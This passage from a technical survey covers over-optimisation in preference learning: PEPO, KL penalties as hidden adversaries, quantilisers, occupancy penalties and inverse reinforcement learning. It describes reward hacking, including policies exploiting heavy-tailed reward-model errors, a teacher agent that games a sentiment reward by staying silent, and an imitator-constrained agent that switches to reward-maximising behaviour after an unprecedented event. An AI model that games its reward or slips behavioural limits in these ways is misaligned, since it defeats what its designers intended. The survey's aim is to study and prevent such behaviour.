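Both methods also depend on knowing where the answers in the comparisons came from. χPO assumes that the reference policy generated them. But developers often train small models on answers from larger ones, whose probabilities they can't see. For example, the widely used comparison dataset UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4.

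*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a three-action example. The data mostly contain the best action, but the reference policy almost always takes a worse one. Because the reference policy rarely takes the best action, χPO treats that action's high estimated reward as unreliable and chooses a worse one.

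Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) splits the comparisons into several non-overlapping parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The modification somewhat reduces the difference in reward that each policy learns from the same preferences. To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability any policy gives each possible answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

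Suppose two policies give three answers the following probabilities:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| PEPO, after rescaling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Averaging the two policies would give 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. PEPO gives the second answer a much higher probability, because it is the only one that is reasonably likely under both policies.

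Taking the minimum of the policies' probabilities for an answer is the same as taking the minimum of their implicit rewards, because all the policies share one reference policy and the lowest probability therefore gives the lowest log-ratio. When we apply the formula for the best policy to these lowest rewards, the reference policy's probabilities cancel, leaving only the minimum probability. PEPO therefore applies the same rule as Coste and colleagues' most cautious ensemble, without any reward models.

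The full method also multiplies each policy's probabilities by an offset before taking the minimum. The offset gives the implicit rewards a common zero point, which they need because each is known only up to a constant for the prompt. It depends on how far a policy has raised or lowered the probability of the answers in the other policies' data. If the second policy in the table had typically halved the probability of those answers, its offset would double its numbers to 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8. With the first policy's numbers unchanged, the final probabilities would be 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17.

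#### Sampling an answer

A language model can write too many answers to add up all the minimums, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws an answer from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's minimum divided by its probability under that policy. If it draws from the first policy in the table, it accepts answer 1 with probability 1/6 and always accepts the other two, so it accepts half of all draws overall. The accepted answers have exactly the probabilities in the last row.

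The more the policies disagree, the more draws this takes. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could output "I don't know" if it has accepted nothing after a set number of draws. In their experiments, however, the policies diverged so much during training that the system rejected almost every draw. Evaluating one model took about 80 hours, even with a limit of around 16 draws per answer.

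The main experiments therefore used a faster version that applies the minimum to each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. This took about an hour and a quarter. Its estimated differences between answers are at least as pessimistic as the full method's, but it doesn't sample from exactly the same distribution.

#### The guarantee

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO in the tabular setting, where the numbers of prompts and answers are finite and the learner treats each answer separately. With N comparisons, the shortfall against a rival policy is at most about

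√( C × e^R × (number of prompts) × (number of answers)² / N ),

where R is the largest possible reward and C now measures how well the data, rather than the reference policy, cover the rival. The developers don't have to know C or who wrote the answers.

The proof works because the data are split among the L policies, so each has its own estimate of how often people prefer the first answer in a pair. The estimate is wins / (comparisons + 2). One estimate may be too high by luck, but the chance that all L are too high is at most e^(−2L/7). When an ensemble's members train on the same data, as in earlier sections, one unlucky sample can make all their estimates wrong. Splitting the data doesn't help if the judges are consistently wrong.

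The theory also doesn't closely match practice. Even with one prompt and three answers, a 95% guarantee requires 19 policies, while the experiments on language models used two to four. The formula squares the number of possible answers, so the limit is too large to be informative for a language model. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem is extending the result beyond the tabular setting.

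#### Results from 7B to 34B

Barla and colleagues trained language models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model's answers beat those it gave before training, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. They compared each method at its best point in training:

| Starting model | PEPO, by token | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
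| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. DPO's loss on held-out comparisons wasn't lowest when its answers were best, so stopping at the lowest loss wouldn't have avoided the decline. Barla and colleagues also report that PEPO improved on DPO with Zephyr, another model with 7 billion parameters, and still performed well with the larger Yi-34B.

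Three policies were enough for Llama and two for the 7B models. Adding more made Zephyr and Mistral worse because each policy then had less data. The comparison with χPO is a fair test of a common situation, but it is weaker evidence of how the methods would compare on data from the reference policy, where χPO's guarantee applies.

PEPO produces several policies, and the system has to run all of them to write an answer. Each policy is a small set of extra weights that adds roughly 0.5% to 1.5% to the size of a shared model. Running them together lets PEPO respond to uncertainty about a new prompt, as a best-of-N system can, and lets an engineer change how cautiously it combines the policies without retraining them. One variant replaces the minimum probability across the policies with the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and a small multiple worked better in practice than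 the one the theory requires.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

A pessimistic method is limited by the quality of its initial reward estimates, and implicit rewards often generalise worse than those of an explicit reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit version adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal summary of an answer into a score, while the implicit version uses the log-ratio as the score.

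They then measured how often each ranked a new pair of answers correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths problems from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
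| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse mainly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when models trained on chat judged maths and code, a result that Razin and colleagues leave largely unexplained.

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of wording. The researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed phrasings of each. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these phrasings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Training had tied the implicit rewards to particular words, which led them to score paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

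Razin and colleagues trace this to how each kind of reward changes during training. Training raises the explicit reward of any answer whose internal summary resembles a preferred answer's, and these summaries tend to reflect meaning. An implicit reward rises only if the probability of the exact words rises. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely. They prove that, in a simplified setting with one-word answers and fixed internal summaries, implicit rewards never do better than chance on words missing from the training data.

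Other researchers had suggested a different cause, that a model with an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The models with implicit rewards never produced a correct route themselves, but they identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the models with explicit rewards.

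This weakness probably limits PEPO as well. Its policies are trained on different comparisons, but they all learn by changing the probabilities of particular words, so they may produce the same poor ranking of paraphrases. The tabular proof doesn't address this problem because it assumes no generalisation from one answer to another.

### What the training loss builds in

All these methods hedge against errors in an estimate of the intended reward. The policy's log-ratio can serve as that estimate because the training loss fits it to people's comparisons. Having a log-ratio isn't enough, since one can be calculated for any two language models that can write the same answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every policy is the best one for its own log-ratio reward, with the matching penalty for leaving the reference policy. This is true even of a policy trained to make spelling mistakes, so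 it isn't evidence that the log-ratio reflects what the designers want.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that ordinary supervised training also produces an implicit reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, imitating demonstrations token by token is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour. To estimate this reward, they compare the finished model's probability for each token with that of a copy saved halfway through training. In one example, they changed a multiplier in a correct calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Further training on these rewards improved all four language models they tested.

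This suggests that the log-ratio can be informative without comparisons, but the reward it recovers explains the demonstrations. It matches the intended reward only if the demonstrators were doing what the designers wanted. If the delivery network had raised the new route's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 by copying drivers, the log-ratio would still be 1.10, the same as after DPO with β at 1. But that number would reflect how often the drivers crossed the lawn, and a lower bound on it wouldn't limit the damage to the grass.

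## Can limits on behaviour do the work of pessimism about reward?

Engineers who have no reward estimate they trust can still limit how far a policy departs from behaviour that people already accept. Such a limit compares the policy's action probabilities with those of the accepted behaviour, and every end-to-end policy outputs action probabilities. The most common example is the KL penalty in RLHF, which is a form of worst-case reasoning about reward. But the penalty's formula determines which rewards the policy is protected against, and these may have little to do with what the designers are unsure about.

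### The adversary inside a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from the objective

average reward r(a) under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy. They write the penalty's weight as 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty, the reverse of the convention for DPO.

Now imagine an adversary who subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action. A negative Δ raises the reward. The adversary must keep to the rule

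sum over a of π₀(a) × exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1,

so large cuts to some rewards require increases in others. To find the most that the adversary can take from a policy π, compare the average cut with the KL penalty:

β × (average Δ under π) − KL(π ‖ π₀) = average under π of log( π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) / π(a) ).

The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Here, the average inside the logarithm is at most the sum in the adversary's rule, which is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The adversary can therefore take no more than (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀). Choosing

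Δ(a) = (1/β) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

obeys the rule and takes exactly that much. What remains is the penalised objective, so maximising reward minus a KL penalty is the same as maximising the worst-case reward. The worst-case cut is also the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy takes each half the time, and β is 1:

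| Action | Reference | Reward | Best policy | Adversary's cut | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 0.62 |

Both actions have a reward of 0.62, so the agent can't gain by changing its mix. If it always took the first action, the adversary could cut that action's reward by 0.69, leaving the agent with 0.31. Choosing between the actions by coin toss would guarantee 0.5.

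Brekelmans and colleagues plot the cuts for each square of a grid world where the reward is 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping onto it and raises the reward for heading towards the water. The allowed set includes such rewards even if nobody suspects that the designers want the agent in the water.

Since no single term in the adversary's rule can exceed 1, an action's reward can fall by at most

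(1/β) × log( 1 / π₀(a) ).

With β at 1, this is 0.69 for an action the reference policy takes half the time, 4.6 for one it takes 1% of the time, and 13.8 for one it takes once in a million. The hedge depends on how rare the action is under the reference policy, not on the evidence about its reward. Two actions that the reference policy takes equally often get the same allowance, even if people have rated one ten thousand times and the other never.

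The delivery robot's programmed reward for crossing the lawn is 9, but the true reward is −20 if the lawn matters. A hedge would therefore have to cover a fall of 29. If the reference policy crosses the lawn on half its trips and β is 1, the hedge covers only 0.69. To cover 29, the reference policy would have to cross the lawn on fewer than about one in four trillion trips. A smaller β widens the set for every action, not just this one, and lowers the value the policy can guarantee.

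The set of reward changes allowed to the adversary also depends on how the objective is written. Engineers sometimes reward a policy's entropy, or randomness, instead of penalising its KL divergence from a uniform reference. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy. With entropy, however, the adversary's rule omits π₀ and becomes "the sum of exp(βΔ(a)) is at most 1". Leaving every reward unchanged breaks this rule whenever there are two or more actions. Plots in earlier work had therefore suggested that such agents weren't robust even to the reward they trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues reverse this conclusion by using the divergence.

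### When errors outgrow the penalty

The allowance grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, so large errors in rare answers can exceed it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer from the reference policy by more than t is 1/t². It then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000, and by 2,000 on average. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 20 in estimated reward with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million, it needs them only 0.001% of the time for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.00015. So a policy can have an enormous estimated reward and almost no KL divergence while its answers are no better than the reference policy's.

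Errors like these are called heavy-tailed. If the errors are instead light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, and independent of the answers' true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. If a policy gave the best of these 1% of the time, that would add about 13 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms) and raise the estimated reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, and the chi-squared penalty from the previous section grows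 much faster than the KL penalty for rare answers.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser caps the probabilities of actions directly. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

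The main guarantee takes one line to prove. Let p(a) be an action's probability under the base distribution. A quantiliser gives it probability p(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and less, usually zero, otherwise. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

average cost under the quantiliser ≤ sum over a of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution.

If the base distribution would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, setting q to 0.01 keeps the risk to at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if nobody knows which action causes the disaster, or that such an action exists. Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee, because drawing N answers makes any given answer at most N times as likely. A KL penalty gives much weaker protection. In the previous section's example, it let the probability of an overrated answer rise from 0.01% to 69%.

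Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, restates this as a worst-case problem. Suppose the utility estimate leaves out a hidden cost, which can be anything that averages at most k under the base distribution. An adversary would put the whole cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised most. The best reply is to raise every action in use by the same factor, which is what a quantiliser does. Its true value is at least

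(average estimated utility of the top fraction q) − k/q.

If estimated utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.005, the guarantee depends on q as follows:

| q | Average estimated utility | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base distribution) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

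So moderate selection is best here, and strong selection is worse than none. But someone has to know k, the amount of harm from ordinary behaviour that the utility estimate misses, and k is a fact about the intended reward.

The bound sometimes rules nothing out. If the base distribution causes a disaster 20% of the time, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 has a bound of 200%. The bound also accounts for hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Suppose ordinary actions have large unseen effects, half of them good and half bad, that cancel out on average. A quantiliser with q at 0.5 could choose only from the bad half. Carey points out that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

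Long sequences of small steps can cause another failure. Suppose a robot is at a keypad where a six-digit code opens a dangerous valve. The base distribution presses digits at random, so each press is ordinary and the code comes up once in a million tries. A quantiliser that treats each press as a separate decision, with q at 0.1, can pick whichever digit it ranks highest, so it can enter the code every time. Each correct press is only ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but over six presses the full code becomes a million times as likely. The original bound would still hold if the harm from each press depended only on that press, but here the harm comes from the combination. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilisers do badly.

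Quantilising whole sequences fixes this. With q at 0.1, the code would come up at most once in 100,000 tries. But the agent could make a whole sequence of actions at most ten times as likely as it would otherwise be. Over a thousand decisions, that allows it to make each chosen action only about 0.2% more likely on average.

### Close to an imitator, far from the person

A limit of this kind is only as safe as the policy it is based on. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a network trained to predict human writing, so it imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy that stays close to the imitator may not stay close to the people it imitates.

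Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third must be near each other. But suppose a person never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the trained policy are identical and press it 0.5% of the time. KL(person ‖ imitator), which imitation training reduces, is only 0.005, and KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero. But KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something the person never does.

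The main theorem concerns new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that has predicted the person well, there is a second that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall, and then predicts whatever actions earn nearly the highest reward. The data can't distinguish the two, because it hasn't snowed yet. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.

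If that extra code takes 100 bits, the twin's weight in the imitator must be at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the original's. That fraction is tiny, but KL divergence depends on its logarithm. Once it snows, a policy can switch to near-maximal reward and add only about 69 nats to the total KL divergence, however long it continues. Over 100,000 actions, that averages 0.0007 nats per action. The bound doesn't depend on how trustworthy the people were.

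More training data barely helps. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

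The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small classifier scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

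With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for many such replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, which suggests that the agent was further from real people than from the reference policy that imitates them. When they made conversations longer without changing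 the budget, the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose, although the average KL per token fell.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern, but it doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events. It is also small, with one task and three usable agents at each budget.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the estimated reward. This happens even if the reference policy is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

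Another response is to train the imitator differently. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learning with KL(learner ‖ expert) as the target, which adds up the divergence at each step along the learner's own path. An imitator with a finite divergence in this direction never does anything the expert would never do. The same is true of any policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator. This is hard to establish from data, because no one can tell from a log of what people did that they would never do something else.

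### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what the person it imitates would do. It keeps the most probable hypotheses about that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis a delivery driver takes the known route 90% of the time and the new one 10%, and under another the split is 60% and 40%. The lowest values are 60% for the known route and 10% for the new one. PEPO would rescale these to sum to 100%, but this imitator leaves them unchanged and uses the remaining 30% as the probability of asking a person what to do.

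If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so

KL(policy ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ person).

A limit on the first is therefore also a limit on the second, and the policy can't exploit behaviour that the imitator merely failed to rule out. This is again worst-case reasoning over an uncertainty set, but the set contains descriptions of a person instead of rewards.

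An earlier result, cited in the paper, shows that the probability of asking eventually goes to zero. The sum of the cube of that probability over all time is finite, so the number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). For a million steps, the bound is 10,000 times some constant.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Members of the critic and reward-model ensembles in earlier sections often made the same errors, which supports their caution.

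Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the shortfall in safety can go to zero.

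Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. They illustrate the difficulty with two unlabelled doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can learn to choose the right door by trial and error. Most earlier work on agents that ask for help either dealt only with safety or compared the agent with a mentor starting from wherever the agent had ended up. Under that comparison, an agent behind the wrong door counted as successful. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and mentor from the same place and compare their total rewards. Two earlier papers also proved guarantees on total reward, but only for a finite number of states.

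Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It measures familiarity by the distance to states where it has already asked, and assumes that what it learned in one state roughly applies nearby. Both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. This would let the delivery robot ask about its first lawn, which it never does under the worst-case rule.

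The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the shortfall grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the average shortfall per step then takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so in practice the robot would need a compact description of its surroundings that still distinguishes grass from pavement.

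### Penalties on visited states

In RLHF, the KL penalty compares the policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different situations, as they did at the keypad. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller whose training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The controller learned to give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

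Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. They assume that the training reward has a correlation r with the intended reward in the situations the reference policy visits. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( estimated gain − √((1 − r²) × D) ),

where D is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, and both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and training raises the estimated reward by 1, the true gain is at least 0.72 when D is 0.5. When D is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

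Like Carey's guarantee, this is a lower bound on the intended reward, and it also needs a number that describes how wrong the estimate is in ordinary behaviour. If drivers routinely cross lawns and the lawn matters, the correlation in their trips will be poor. An engineer could find this out by measuring the correlation, but the penalty alone doesn't provide that information, so people would have to judge the trips.

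They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a bound in general. In four simulated tasks, the median true rewards were as follows, with higher numbers better and the traffic and glucose scores in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
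| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For insulin, the improvement came from applying the penalty to visited states, since a chi-squared penalty on actions alone scored −74.8. The researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, which a real designer couldn't do. Penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, but they are harder to apply because nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training another network to tell the two policies' experiences apart. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty remains vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors even when it applies to visited states.

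The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the answer is a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over several turns or with tools.

A penalty during training also limits behaviour only in the training environment. When the delivery network reaches a town with unfamiliar streets, it can move far from the reference policy unless the system runs both policies and enforces the limit at each decision. Cohen and colleagues' agents did this with a network designed so that they could not exceed the budget. An enforced cap on probabilities applies whatever goal the policy pursues, including the goal of an agent that had learned to run past the coin. But engineers have to keep the reference policy running, and it must behave acceptably in the new town.

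### The cost of staying close

Limits on behaviour block good unfamiliar actions as well as bad ones. Suppose a safe reference policy earns an estimated reward of 10. A better policy earns 14 at a distance of 4 from the reference, and a policy that exploits an error in the reward earns 50 at a distance of 9. If we subtract λ times the distance from each estimate, no λ ranks the better policy first, because it beats the reference only when λ is below 1 and beats the exploit only when λ is above 7.2.

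In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often a suitable λ exists for penalties on visited states. They used four small grid worlds, each with an exploitable reward. For each of ten training runs, they checked whether any λ would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the exploit. They tried two ways of turning the agents' value estimates into probabilities and two measures of distance. In a world where a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, no run had a suitable λ under any of the four combinations. In the tomato world, 30% of runs had one under one combination, and none did under the others. The highest rate was 100%, in a world where a supervisor is sometimes absent.

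This test is stricter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who asked only whether a penalised policy could improve on the reference. The two results are compatible. In the pandemic task, the best penalty on visited states raised the score from −12.3 to −10.2, but training on the true reward reached −2.65.

Opryshko and colleagues instead propose checking the experiences the agent learns from. When the agent has a surprising experience, their method trains two temporary copies of it, one with the experience and one without. The method scores both copies with the agent's current reward and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In seven tasks, agents trained this way, with no penalty for departing from a reference policy, did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

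The method needs some initial data free of exploits, and it can't catch an error that the reward estimate already contains. If the estimate gives 9 for crossing a lawn, the method will accept more crossings. A reference policy that never crosses lawns would keep the robot off the grass, but it would do so even if crossing were allowed. Someone would then have to show or tell the robot that it can take the shortcut.

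## Can the reward behind a trained policy's behaviour be recovered?

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or a record of what it did, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000, and researchers have since used the method to study animals and to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Applied to a trained network, it produces an as-if reward, which might supply the reward estimate that an end-to-end policy lacks.

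The inference needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, called a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones. The simplest assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes that better actions are only more likely:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

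where Q is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The maximum causal entropy model is similar, but assumes that the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so under the first model it is consistent with any behaviour. Less trivially, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to each one if all runs last equally long.

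Potential shaping changes a reward much more visibly. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount.

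Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five squares and earns 1 for reaching square 5, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. If shaping gives square 2 a potential of 100 and the other squares a potential of 0, stepping onto square 2 adds 90 to the reward and stepping off it subtracts 100. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90 and cancels the gain. Someone reading the shaped reward might think that square 2 was the agent's main goal, but an agent trained on it would behave exactly as one trained on the original reward.

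The inferred reward also depends on how rational the agent is assumed to be. The delivery network in the first section gave the new route a probability of 0.7 and the known route 0.3. Under Boltzmann rationality, β times the difference in value must be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The new route could be better by 0.85 with β at 1, or by 8.5 with β at 0.1. It could also be worse by 0.85 with β at −1, which describes an agent that tends to choose the lower-valued option. Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't remove the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model will always find degenerate solutions among the candidates.

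A different ambiguity appears when the training environment never separates two things. Put a ball on square 5 of the corridor and leave it there throughout training. One candidate reward pays 1 for reaching the ball, and the other pays 1 for reaching square 5. From square 3, moving right is worth 0.9 under either reward, and moving left and then turning back is worth 0.73. An agent with β at 5 therefore moves right about 70% of the time under both. The two rewards also agree on every other square, so an observer could watch forever without telling them apart. Then someone moves the ball to square 1:

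| Candidate reward | Ball on square 5, as in training | Ball on square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the ball | Right 70% of the time | Left 70% of the time |
| 1 for reaching square 5 | Right 70% of the time | Right 70% of the time |

Any mixture of the two rewards whose weights add up to 1 fits the training behaviour equally well, which is a simple version of the CoinRun problem.

### What behaviour can establish

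Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward each behavioural model leaves. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping and one other change, called S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for arriving in particular states but keeps each action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, we can add 1,000 to the reward for arriving in the first room and subtract 1,000 from the reward for arriving in the second.

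Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the original environment, so if the behavioural model is right, the recovered reward is good enough for use there. Optimal behaviour reveals less. It shows which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, because an agent that never makes mistakes gives no evidence about which mistakes would be worse.

Practical methods work well in the original environment. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a reward as a Python program and repeatedly revise it until it separates an expert's behaviour from other behaviour. On four simulated walking and running robots, agents trained on the recovered programs earned 77% to 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward. A program is also easier to inspect than a network. In the corridor, a reader could see whether the program mentioned the ball or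 the square, but the data would support both versions equally.

The guarantee disappears when the environment changes even slightly. Suppose the action that led to each room half the time now leads to the first room 51% of the time. The added rewards no longer cancel, and the action appears to be worth 20 more than it is. Similarly, if the discount factor in the corridor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, a visit to square 2 lowers the total reward by 5, and an agent on square 1 would do better to stay there than to collect the reward of 1. The behaviour doesn't limit the size of these additions, so Skalse and Abate can prove that some of the rewards that fit it are as wrong in the new environment as a reward can be. A method biased towards small or simple rewards would probably not put a potential of 100 on an arbitrary square, but that bias comes from the method, not the behaviour.

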